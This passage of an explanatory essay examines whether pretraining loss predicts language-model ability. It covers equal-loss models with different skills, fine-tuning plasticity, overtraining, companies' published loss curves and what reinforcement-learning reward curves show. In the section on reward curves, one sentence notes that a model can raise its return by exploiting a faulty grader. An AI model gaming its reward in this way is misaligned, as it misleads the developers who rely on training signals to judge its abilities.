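where $L$ is the loss and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants fitted to each task. Only 18 of 46 tasks (39%) fitted well. On the other 28, scores jumped suddenly, got worse as loss fell, rose and then fell, or showed a lot of noise or no trend at all.

That figure describes how easily researchers can extrapolate a curve, not whether models with equal loss have equal ability. Even if a score jumps at a certain loss, two models with the same loss can still have the same score. Some of the irregularity also comes from how people run the tests. On CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, Lourie, Hu and Cho found that scores rose and fell in one team's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's. The teams used different numbers of answer options, among other differences.

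### Different parameters behind the same predictions

Even with identical data, many settings of a network's parameters can give nearly the same predictions. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) was the first to show in controlled experiments that these settings can differ in how well the network performs on downstream tasks.

Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on ordinary text, so Liu and colleagues generated artificial text from sources whose probabilities they could calculate exactly. One source was a random grammar that builds sentences as branching trees. The models had to fill in a hidden token in each sentence, and the lowest possible loss on this task was 3.196.

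The researchers then tested whether they could identify the tree's grammatical categories, which never appear in the text, from a model's internal activity. They froze the network and trained only a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on its activity. The table compares two networks with the same design and 235 million parameters each, along with a hypothetical model.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on category A | Accuracy on category B |
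|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The adversarial training added an objective designed to make the model worse at later tasks without raising its loss. The resulting model did worse on category B than an ordinary network with only 9 million parameters. The lookup table is an imaginary model that produces exactly correct probabilities and has no other internal activity for a classifier to use. It has the lowest possible loss but the worst accuracy, so it complements the letter-Z case by showing that a low loss doesn't guarantee ability.

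Models with the same loss also differed in ability without any sabotage. Accuracy kept rising when training continued after the loss had stopped falling. Larger models were also 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points more accurate than smaller ones with almost the same loss, depending on the source of the text.

The same paper gives a small example of how two perfect predictors can differ. A network must predict the one hidden bracket in a sequence with equal numbers of left and right brackets. It can count the visible brackets to see which kind has fewer, or it can combine a large number of random features until they happen to give the right answers. Both methods have zero loss. If the next task is to measure how unbalanced other sequences are, only the network that learned to count has already learned something useful.

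Liu and colleagues proved that in this example the counting solution is the flattest one, meaning that small changes to its parameters raise the loss least. If someone adds random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to every parameter of a model at its lowest loss, the loss rises on average by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ adds up the curvature along every parameter. On the grammar data, the trace was 8.0 for the ordinary network and 19.3 for the adversarial one, so the same noise would raise the adversarial network's loss more than twice as much. Ordinary training tends towards flat solutions because each update uses a random sample of text. This randomness keeps moving the parameters even after the loss has reached its minimum, and they slowly drift to where small changes affect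 the loss less.

The clearest differences in these experiments appeared close to the lowest possible loss, which real language models have not reached. *Nexus* (2026) provides some evidence from more realistic training. It changed the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters) for models with up to 3 billion parameters, and the models did better on downstream tasks at nearly the same pretraining loss.

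Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the optimiser's settings had almost no effect, but they compared only common settings, such as two learning rates and two values of weight decay. Their result suggests that standard methods reach similar solutions, though they accept that an unusual method might not. In *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026), training a 130-million-parameter model with two different optimisers gave losses 0.017 apart, but average accuracies of 41.7% and 42.0%. The 0.3-point difference in accuracy is mostly noise, especially since models of this size are close to guessing on several of the tests.

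### Base models that adapt better

Developers rarely release a base model as it is, so they also care about how well it responds to fine-tuning. Researchers call this its plasticity. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, studied how it depends on weight decay, the training setting that pulls parameters towards zero. For each parameter $\theta$, the rule is:

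$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma\lambda\theta$$

Here $\gamma$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.0004 and the usual weight decay of 0.1, each step removes 0.004% of every parameter.

Han and colleagues pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with different values of the weight decay $\lambda$ and kept everything else the same. They then fine-tuned the models in the same way on 12 tasks, six of which required step-by-step reasoning in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. The table shows which weight decay gave the lowest pretraining loss and which gave the best average result on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

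| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Lowest loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, the model with the lowest loss was not the best one. The two values agree for the largest model, but the researchers tried only three values for it (0, 0.1 and 1.0).

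The reversal is clearest in the OLMo-2 models trained on 140 tokens per parameter. Their losses were 2.6088 with a weight decay of 0.1, 2.6208 with 0.3 and 2.7064 with 1.0. The last model's perplexity was about 10% higher than the first's, yet both models with the higher losses did noticeably better than the first after fine-tuning. The advantage of higher weight decay doesn't seem to depend on one particular set of fine-tuning settings. It persisted when Han and colleagues fine-tuned 216 models from the OLMo-2 group trained on 20 tokens per parameter, using different learning rates, batch sizes and weight decays.

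It is less clear why this happens. Models pretrained with more weight decay overfitted their training text less, and simple classifiers could more easily identify the topic or sentiment of a text from the models' internal activity, so fine-tuning might only need to refine features that the models already have. These findings are correlations, so they don't establish the cause.

Another possible reason is that loss doesn't measure how often a model produces a complete good answer. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) uses the term "coverage" for the probability that a base model gives to good answers. Suppose two models have the same loss, but one solves a problem in 1 of 100 attempts and the other in 1 of 100,000. If a developer samples 100 answers from each model and keeps the best, the chance that the sample includes a solution is 63% for the first model and 0.1% for the second. The paper also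 argues that ordinary pretraining tends to improve coverage as it lowers the loss, which helps explain why loss is usually a good guide to ability.

### When more pretraining makes the final model worse

Developers often train small models far beyond the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that make the best use of computing power, because a small model costs less to run. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that this extra training can make a model harder to fine-tune. They studied versions of OLMo-1B, a billion-parameter model, that its developers had saved during pretraining. The base model improved on every test as training tokens rose from 2.3 trillion to 3 trillion.

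Springer and colleagues then fine-tuned both versions on conversations that teach a model to follow instructions. Afterward, the version with more pretraining was about 3% worse at following instructions and 2% worse on school science questions. Overall, it performed only as well as a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so half of its pretraining did not improve the finished system. The researchers had chosen the best fine-tuning learning rate for each version, so an unsuitable rate is unlikely to explain the difference.

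They call this catastrophic overtraining and attribute it to models becoming more fragile as pretraining continues. When they added the same amount of random noise to the parameters of small models, it did more damage the longer a model had trained. Suppose extra pretraining lowers the base model's loss by 0.01, but fine-tuning then raises that loss by 0.08 instead of 0.05. The final loss is 0.02 higher than without the extra pretraining.

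Springer and colleagues prove that this must eventually happen in a very simple network, which learns the strongest features of its data first and weaker ones later. Learning a feature of strength $s$ lowers the loss by $s^2$. It also gives noise another way to do harm, which costs $2d\gamma^2 s$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the data and $\gamma^2$ is here the variance of the noise. The net change in loss is

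$$(2d\gamma^2 - s)\,s$$

If $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and increases the loss caused by noise by 1, so the feature is well worth learning. Learning a feature of strength 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.09 but increases the loss caused by noise by 0.15. Once pretraining reaches features this weak, more pretraining makes the model worse after noise is added.

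The number of tokens may not be the main cause. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, and Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) found in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that models become sharper, or less flat, as the rate falls. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, sharpness and forgetting stayed fairly steady until the learning rate started to fall, and then both surged. Rofin and colleagues call the evidence convincing but do not claim causation.

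Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models, and the ones trained on more tokens were still more fragile. The number of tokens therefore seems to explain the fragility, but a longer run also spends more steps at low learning rates, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two effects.

A lower learning rate during fine-tuning reduces how much a model forgets. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned models to the same loss on the new task, those with lower learning rates had forgotten less. With a very low rate, though, the model may not learn the new task well enough.

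### Molecules as a harder case

In ordinary language, models with lower loss tend to get better results. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) found a much weaker link between loss and results in chemistry. Their models read molecules written as strings of symbols (ethanol is CCO) and learned to fill in hidden symbols. The researchers varied model size up to 204 million parameters and training data from 0.7 to 42.4 billion tokens, then tested the models on 36 tasks, such as predicting whether a molecule acts against HIV.

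Increasing model size, data or training time always lowered the pretraining loss, but the effect on task results depended on which was increased. Larger models usually did better. More data helped up to about 2.7 billion tokens, after which results levelled off or got worse. With longer training, results peaked before the model had trained on all its data once. On 26 of the 36 tasks, linear-probe results tended to get worse as longer training lowered the loss.

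Unfamiliarity with the test molecules doesn't explain this, because the models also got steadily better at filling in missing symbols in those molecules. A more likely reason is that web text contains explanations and worked answers similar to those in language benchmarks, whereas a string of atoms contains no information about what the molecule does in the body. A model can keep improving at the grammar of these strings without learning more about the molecules' effects.

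Flatness didn't predict the results either. Liu and colleagues' measure of it, the trace of the Hessian, fell fairly steadily during pretraining while task results levelled off or declined, so it isn't a general replacement for loss. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) found a similar gap between loss and task results in models of brain recordings. As one model's loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079, its score after fine-tuning dropped from 59.05% to 57.07%.

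### Why so many language models still fall on one curve

These results seem to conflict with the experiments in which language models with the same loss scored about the same, however they had reached it. Much of the conflict disappears once we separate base models from fine-tuned ones. Qin and colleagues and Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested their models without fine-tuning. In the weight-decay study, too, the OLMo-2 models trained on 140 tokens per parameter scored higher before fine-tuning if they had lower loss, with accuracies of 61%, 60% and 56% on five standard benchmarks. Springer and colleagues' base models also kept improving with more pretraining. In these last two studies the order changed only after fine-tuning, so loss was a good guide to the base models' abilities but predicted their abilities after fine-tuning less well.

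The training data also differed. The single curve held for models trained on the same or closely related text, but Llama models trained on C4 don't share a curve with those trained on FineWeb-Edu. The chemical models were trained without text describing the properties they had to predict.

A trend between loss and ability can also be easier to see across a wide range of losses. A chart that runs from very weak to fairly strong models can show a clear curve even if neighbouring points are out of order. Lourie, Hu and Cho found no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, in one group of models with similar losses, but they did find one in another group with a wider range. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models with 150 million parameters. All seven models trained on deliberately altered text beat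 the baseline, and models with lower loss were generally more accurate, but the most accurate model had only the third-lowest loss.

It is unclear how much of this applies to the largest systems. The weight-decay study went up to 4 billion parameters, and it suggests that a much lower loss may outweigh better plasticity in very large models. Springer and colleagues saw no overtraining in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B. The larger model might show the same problem with more training.

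Ivanov's 19 models came from different developers, had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, and had all been through post-training, yet perplexity and release date together predicted their scores well. A large gap in loss between two general language models is therefore good evidence of a gap in ability. A gap of 0.01 is weak evidence, and a developer choosing between two models that close would learn more by fine-tuning both and testing them on a small sample of the intended task.

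## Post-training gains that pretraining loss does not record

A base model's pretraining loss is fixed when pretraining ends. Its developer may then spend months on reinforcement learning, build tools for the model and let it reason for longer. The finished system can be far more capable than the base model, but both have the same value on a chart of pretraining loss. We can use the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 to estimate how much progress came from this later work, and the estimate differs from year to year.

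### How a system improves while its loss stays the same

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's success rate just by changing how often it uses each of its existing methods. Suppose a base model answers a maths problem immediately in 90% of attempts and is right in 20% of those. In the other 10% it works through the problem first, and is right 70% of the time. Its overall success rate is 25%. Training rewards correct answers, so the model works through problems more often. If it does so in 95% of attempts after training, its success rate is 67.5%, even though neither method has become more reliable. Real training probably improves the methods too, although researchers dispute whether it adds abilities that the base model lacked.

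Recovering from mistakes is another skill that barely affects the loss. In a loss test, every prediction follows text that somebody else wrote, most of it finished work. When a model writes a program itself, it has to continue from its own output, including any errors. Published code rarely contains the author's false starts, so pretraining offers few examples of people noticing and fixing errors. In reinforcement learning, the model practises on its own attempts and can learn to correct its mistakes.

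Longer reasoning doesn't require any change to the parameters. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so writing out intermediate steps gives it more computation before it settles on an answer, as well as a record of its partial results. It can also try several approaches. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

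$$1-(1-0.10)^{20}\approx 0.88$$

A model that can identify the successful attempt, for example by running a test, solves the problem 88% of the time with the same parameters and loss.

Tools work in a similar way. A model that multiplies two twelve-digit numbers incorrectly can write and run one line of code to get the product. An agent repairing a program can read the error message from a failed test instead of predicting the failure.

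Post-training teaches a model to respond like an assistant and to write in ways that earn reward, so it may become worse at predicting ordinary documents while becoming better at tasks. Measuring the pretraining loss again after post-training therefore wouldn't capture these gains.

### Same loss, different scores

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan responded to OpenAI's loss curve by publishing Anthropic's own, and compared both with the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. The values below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the charts. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is a common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

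| Model | Release | Base model's loss, on its developer's own measure | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | about 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | about 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | about 140 |

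From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. The main change was reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, which OpenAI introduced with the o-series. Anthropic's three Sonnet models gained about 10 points in eight months while their loss stayed constant. Losses this close suggest that each company built its models on the same base model or on very similar ones. If so, the comparison is almost a controlled experiment in post-training.

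GPT-4.5's loss was 0.026 lower than o3's, but it scored 12 points lower, so ranking the two by loss would give the wrong order. GPT-4.5 was a larger model but lacked the o-series' training in long reasoning. It still scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, which also lacked that training, so its stronger pretraining seems to have helped. Loss may therefore remain a fair guide among models with similar post-training.

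The scores favour Claude in comparisons between the companies, because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. This matters less for comparisons within one company. o3 also scores higher than o1 on Epoch AI's public index, at 147.1 against 142.7, and the 90% confidence intervals don't overlap. Reasoning training helps most on problems with checkable answers, the kind most benchmarks contain, so both indexes may overstate how much these models improved at other work.

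### Two curves without a common scale

Losses on Anthropic's and OpenAI's measures cannot be compared directly. Claude 1, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's measure, while GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, had a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's. A direct comparison would wrongly imply that Anthropic's first commercial model is a far better predictor than OpenAI's newest one.

The gap comes from how the companies measure loss. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, each company measures loss on its own code, and one codebase may be easier to predict than another. The companies may also use different units. If tokens in a codebase average three characters, a loss of 0.90 per token equals 0.30 per character, so a change of unit alone could produce a gap of this size.

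Kaplan's advice to compare only the shapes of the curves also rules out comparing their slopes in raw units. Dividing every loss by three divides the yearly fall by three as well, so "OpenAI's loss fell by more this year than Anthropic's" is meaningless in raw units. A ratio within one curve stays the same because the unit cancels, so we can still ask how much faster each company's loss has fallen recently than it did before.

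Anthropic's curve is harder to interpret than OpenAI's. 机器之心 describes it as falling much more steeply in 2026, with losses of 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April, 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 (the strongest released model), and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. The loss fell by an average of about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by roughly double that, about 0.043 a year, from Mythos Preview to the unreleased model. This comparison may understate the change because it counts any sharp drop just before April as part of the earlier period. Nearly half of the fall since April is the gap between Fable 5.2 and the unreleased model.

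### OpenAI's curve bends in 2026

Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's losses. The best fit put the join in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that point and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased November model, whose loss was 0.732, well below GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 in the same month. Including it would have made the recent slope steeper, but this would have exaggerated the change because the series contains no unreleased models from earlier years.

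The ratio is still imprecise, because a fit of this kind has to estimate a starting level, two slopes and the date where they join from at most 13 models. 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times. If OpenAI didn't correct for its change of tokenizer in 2024, the ratio is also too high, because the change hid some of the earlier improvement. For example, if the true fall before 2026 was 0.032 a year, the same recent slope would be about five times as steep instead of seven.

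The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no sevenfold acceleration. Epoch AI found that the highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Seven times that rate would be nearly 100 points a year, more than four times the gap between GPT-4o and o3. Scores have risen somewhat faster than the trend in 2026, but far more slowly than 100 points a year.

Part of the mismatch is arithmetic. Suppose the index gains 14 points a year, 2 from lower loss and 12 from post-training. If the loss then falls seven times as fast and nothing else changes, pretraining contributes 14 points a year and the total becomes 26. The growth of the index less than doubles because pretraining was only a small part of it.

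But this may not explain the whole mismatch. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o on the AECI with a loss 0.028 lower, a gain of about 3.6 points for each 0.01 drop in loss. At that rate, the drop of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points. Astra scored 176.4, only 27 points higher than o3, even though post-training also improved in the 19 months between them. Either the comparison with GPT-4.5 overstates the effect of lower loss, perhaps because GPT-4.5 also had newer post-training than GPT-4o, or recent drops in measured loss have added fewer points than earlier drops of the same size.

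### What could have caused the bend

One explanation is that research has sped up. Kaplan says that better algorithms have driven so much recent progress that training compute is now a much poorer guide to capability than loss is. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, says that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations in training. If AI agents now help researchers find and test better algorithms faster, losses should keep falling quickly. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effects of better methods from those of larger training runs.

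In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation, which is that OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and then caught up. OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 codenamed Spud as the result of two years of research. By then OpenAI also had much more computing power than it had used for its earlier base models. gw thinks five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for a very large training run of three or four months. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this account, but thinks other explanations should have to beat it.

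The long-run average makes the catch-up account plausible. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a loss of about 0.91, and the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year between it and GPT-6.2 Astra. A steady decline at that rate would have reached the same loss without a bend, while a long delay followed by rapid catch-up would produce a chart much like OpenAI's.

Anthropic's curve also supports gw's backlog explanation, at least for the size of the bend. Both companies have access to AI agents, so if agents were the main cause, the fall in Anthropic's loss should have sped up by a similar ratio. The published figures suggest that its rate only about doubled, even with the unreleased models included. Both explanations could be partly true, since faster research would also help a company work through a backlog. They differ most in their predictions for 2027. A backlog runs out, so if gw is right,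 the fall in loss should slow down. The November internal model shows only that it had not slowed by then.

Toby Ord raises another possibility, that the curve partly reflects what OpenAI measured. OpenAI tested its models on code, and developers have put more emphasis on code when training recent models. Suppose a developer adds code to the training data, and the loss on code falls from 0.90 to 0.80 while the loss on English stays at 2.00. The measured loss would fall by 0.10 on a test made only of code, but by only 0.01 on a test with 10% code and 90% English.

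Researchers knew about this kind of problem well before OpenAI published its chart. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a single held-out collection mixes domains with different patterns of language, and built a benchmark that measures models on 546 domains. Per-domain results for OpenAI's models would show whether their predictions of medical articles or fiction improved as suddenly as their predictions of code.

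A gradual shift towards code could produce a sudden bend, because the loss on the chart changes only when a developer trains a new base model. If OpenAI used similar base models for several years while its priorities moved towards coding, the change in training data would appear all at once in the next generation. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that the shape is an artefact. The best direct evidence on the code question comes from Ivanov, who measured open models on several kinds of text.

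### Ivanov's estimate from open models

OpenAI's chart doesn't separate the effect of lower loss from that of better post-training, because both changed over time. Ivanov tried to separate them with the regression on 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov included every such model with a score on the Epoch index and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the machine.

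The regression has the form

$$\text{ECI} = a + b\,\ell + c\,t$$

Here $\ell$ is the base model's log-perplexity, adjusted so that it doesn't depend on the tokenizer, and $t$ is the finished model's release date in years. The coefficient $b$ is the change in score that goes with a change in log-perplexity, and $c$ is the yearly gain among models whose base models predict text equally well. The fitting procedure sets $a$, $b$ and $c$ so that the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

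Ivanov estimated $c$ at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. If two base models have the same perplexity and their finished versions come out a year apart, the formula predicts that the newer version will score 6.9 points higher. Ivanov then used Epoch AI's method to measure how fast the best open reasoning models were improving, and got 13.3 points a year. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. On this estimate, about half of the progress would have occurred even if base models had stopped improving at prediction.

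Ivanov measured perplexity only on text newer than the models' training data, so the models couldn't have memorised it. The percentage was nearly the same on code as on web pages, which weakens Ord's objection.

Ivanov's result doesn't fully answer the objection, though. Scores on individual datasets were less closely correlated than scores on the mixtures, and OpenAI's test is a small sample from a single company's codebase. OpenAI may also have changed its training data in a way these open developers did not. The result makes it less likely that the drop is entirely an artefact, but we can't tell from it how much of the fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would remain on ordinary English.

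The 52% also depends on what the release date represents. Post-training improves over time, but so do other things that perplexity may not capture. Two base models can predict text equally well and still differ in what they learned or in how well they respond to fine-tuning. Newer models may also have had more training on problems that resemble the benchmarks. The release-date term in the regression includes all of these effects, so "progress at fixed perplexity" describes the 6.9 points more accurately than "progress from post-training".

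Measurement error can bias the estimate in the same direction. If the perplexities are noisy, the regression will tend to underestimate how much perplexity matters. Because newer models usually have lower perplexity, the regression would attribute some of perplexity's effect to the release date.

The formula also assumes that a year of progress in post-training adds as many points to a weak base model as to a strong one, which may be wrong. If post-training mostly harnesses what a model learned in pretraining, as Pachocki thinks, better base models should benefit more from it, and the two contributions would multiply rather than add. We could not then use a single percentage to split the credit between them.

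The 6.9-point figure covers all 19 models, including small ones, while the 13.3-point figure covers only the best open models at each date. If small models improved unusually fast, perhaps by learning from the outputs of larger ones, the 52% ratio between the figures would overstate what happened at the frontier. Ivanov found that simple changes to the method made little difference. Larger changes, such as using models from only one developer, sometimes moved the estimate more, but 52% stayed within the margin of error every time. The regression fits the existing data very well, with an $R^2$ of 0.90, but it has not yet been tested on new models.

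Ivanov doubts how far the result applies to closed models, and their published scores offer some support for this. Claude's Sonnet models gained about 10 AECI points in eight months at a constant loss, or roughly 15 a year. On Epoch AI's public index, o3 scored 4.4 points more than o1 after four months, or about 13 a year, with almost the same loss. Both rates are about twice Ivanov's 6.9 points a year, but they come from short periods and a few models. Given the uncertainty in the o1 and o3 scores alone, the rate between those two models could be anywhere from about 5 to 23 points a year.

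The regression also leaves out the largest single gain in the published data, the 15.5-point improvement from GPT-4o to o1 at the same loss, because all 19 models were already reasoning models. The share of progress at fixed perplexity could be much higher than 52% over a period that includes this step.

### Which periods owed most to pretraining

Much of the improvement from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, in early 2023, came from pretraining. The loss fell from about 0.99 to 0.91, a drop more than half as large as the total drop from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra over the following three and a half years.

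From then until late 2025, post-training produced most of OpenAI's gains, and GPT-5.2's loss was still close to GPT-4's. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model whose lower loss brought a better score than GPT-4o's. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score on the index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several possible growth curves by how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, on three of the four capability measures. So the index accelerated while OpenAI's loss was almost flat.

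Anthropic's pretraining loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, so pretraining was clearly contributing to progress. Over the next eight months, its Sonnet models improved entirely or almost entirely through post-training. They gained about 15 points a year on the AECI, as fast as the index's long-run trend, so post-training could sustain normal progress with little or no further drop in loss.

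By April 2026 the loss had fallen to 0.250, and the AECI had started to climb faster. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart a jump of about 8 points in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The size of the acceleration depends heavily on where the trend line bends. With the bend at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the bend at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28, but the part of the line after the bend then covers only two months.

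The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of comments begun in 2024, suggests that the new base model may not explain the whole acceleration. OpenAI's growth on the public index roughly doubled in 2024, when the company adopted reasoning training on a large scale. Anthropic's growth did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Since each company had one acceleration of about the same size, Anthropic's may be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later. Claude's loss also fell over this period, so pretraining probably helped too, but the published figures aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

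The evidence for pretraining is stronger for the rest of 2026 because Anthropic's charts also include three unreleased models. The table compares each with a released model from about the same time.

| Released model: loss and AECI | Unreleased model: loss and AECI | Gap in loss | Gap in AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1: 0.248 and 174.6 | August model: 0.238 and 175.8 | 0.010 | 1.2 |
| Opus 5.5: 0.243 and 177.4 | September model: 0.231 and 181.8 | 0.012 | 4.4 |
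| Fable 5.2: 0.237 and 179.4 | November model: 0.225 and 186.3 | 0.012 | 6.9 |

In every pair, the model with the lower loss scored higher. The models in each pair are close in date, so general progress in post-training is less likely to explain the difference, although the unreleased models may have had different post-training. The gaps in score vary much more than the gaps in loss.

Scores also kept rising at roughly the same loss. Fable 5.2 scored 3.6 points higher than August's unreleased model, with a loss only 0.001 lower. Opus 5.5 scored 1.6 points higher than that model, even though its loss was 0.005 higher.

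OpenAI's pretraining started to improve again with GPT-5.3, according to Don't Worry About the Vase, and the loss has fallen quickly since. Both companies' gains in 2026 therefore seem to combine better base models with better post-training. The share of OpenAI's gains that came from pretraining is especially uncertain, because nobody outside the company knows how much of the fall in its loss is specific to code.

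## What a rising reward curve shows

Much of the post-training behind these gains was reinforcement learning. During a training run, developers plot the model's average return, and the curve usually rises. A model can sometimes raise its return by exploiting a faulty grader. Even when every reward is correct, a rising curve shows only that the model succeeds more often on the tasks in its environment. It doesn't show how big an advance this is, or whether the model can now solve problems it couldn't solve before.

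### Why return has no natural scale

How much the average return rises depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose an environment has 80 easy problems and 20 hard ones, each worth 1 point. Going from 50% to 100% on the easy problems raises the average return by 0.40. Going from 0% to 50% on the hard ones raises it by only 0.10, though this is probably the bigger advance. With 20 easy problems and 80 hard ones, the gain would be 0.10 on the easy problems and 0.40 on the hard ones.

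Return also has a maximum. Once a model solves every problem in the environment, the curve stays flat, even if the model gets better at harder problems elsewhere.

Return can also stay at zero for a long time. Many developers use GRPO, which has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each reward with the group's average. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

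A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will succeed at least once in only about 0.16% of groups of 16 attempts. After a few successes, the chance grows and the curve can rise quickly. Until then, the curve looks the same whether the chance is one in ten thousand or one in ten billion.

### Intrinsic performance

Even between zero and the maximum, equal increases in return can require very different amounts of additional skill. In StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooting game, the player earns 1 point for destroying each enemy and 10 for reaching the end of the level. An average return of 5 or 10 requires some ability to aim and dodge, but a player who can do that needs little more skill to reach 15 or 20. Learning curves for the game are therefore uneven.

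Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, proposed measuring performance in units of compute instead. A model's intrinsic performance is the least training compute that a model of any size in the same family needs to reach the same return. The table gives an example with three imaginary models and made-up units of compute.

| Average return | Small model | Medium model | Large model | Intrinsic performance |
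|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| 20 | never | 14 | 12 | 12 |

Raising the return from 5 to 10 takes four times as much compute, while raising it from 10 to 20 takes only 1.5 times as much. The second step is twice as big in points but much smaller in intrinsic performance.

The direct way to calculate this would be to train models of many sizes, several times each, and find the cheapest for every return. That is expensive, and the learning curves are noisy. Hilton and colleagues instead fitted one formula to all the curves together:

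$$\frac{1}{f(R)^{s}} = \left(\frac{a}{N}\right)^{p} + \left(\frac{b}{E}\right)^{q}$$

$R$ is the average return, $N$ the number of parameters and $E$ the number of interactions with the environment. The function $f$ converts a return into intrinsic performance, and the other symbols are constants. The researchers smoothed the curves and dropped the earliest part of training, which followed a different pattern. They then used an optimiser to try values for the constants, and for each set of values a second routine found the best $f$ that never decreases. They kept the constants and $f$ that gave the smallest error.

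Part of the resulting smoothness follows from the definition of intrinsic performance. The most efficient model at each compute budget has an intrinsic performance equal to its compute, so the frontier is a straight line for any game. The definition does not require the learning curves of individual models to follow the formula, but they did in three simple video games, a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and a task of recognising handwritten digits. The formula has nearly the same form as the scaling law for loss, with one term for model size and one for the amount of experience.

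The method makes curves easier to compare, but it limits forecasting. The function $f$ now contains all the unevenness of the game, and the researchers can fit it only for returns that some model has reached. They can predict how much sooner a larger model will reach a return of 20, but not how far returns will rise above the highest one so far. Intrinsic performance also describes how much training one family of models needs to reach a return, not how hard that return is for people. A person reaches 20 in StarPilot after a few rounds. Hilton and colleagues estimate that an infinitely large model of their type, trained from scratch, would need 18 million interactions, about 10,000 times as many as a person.

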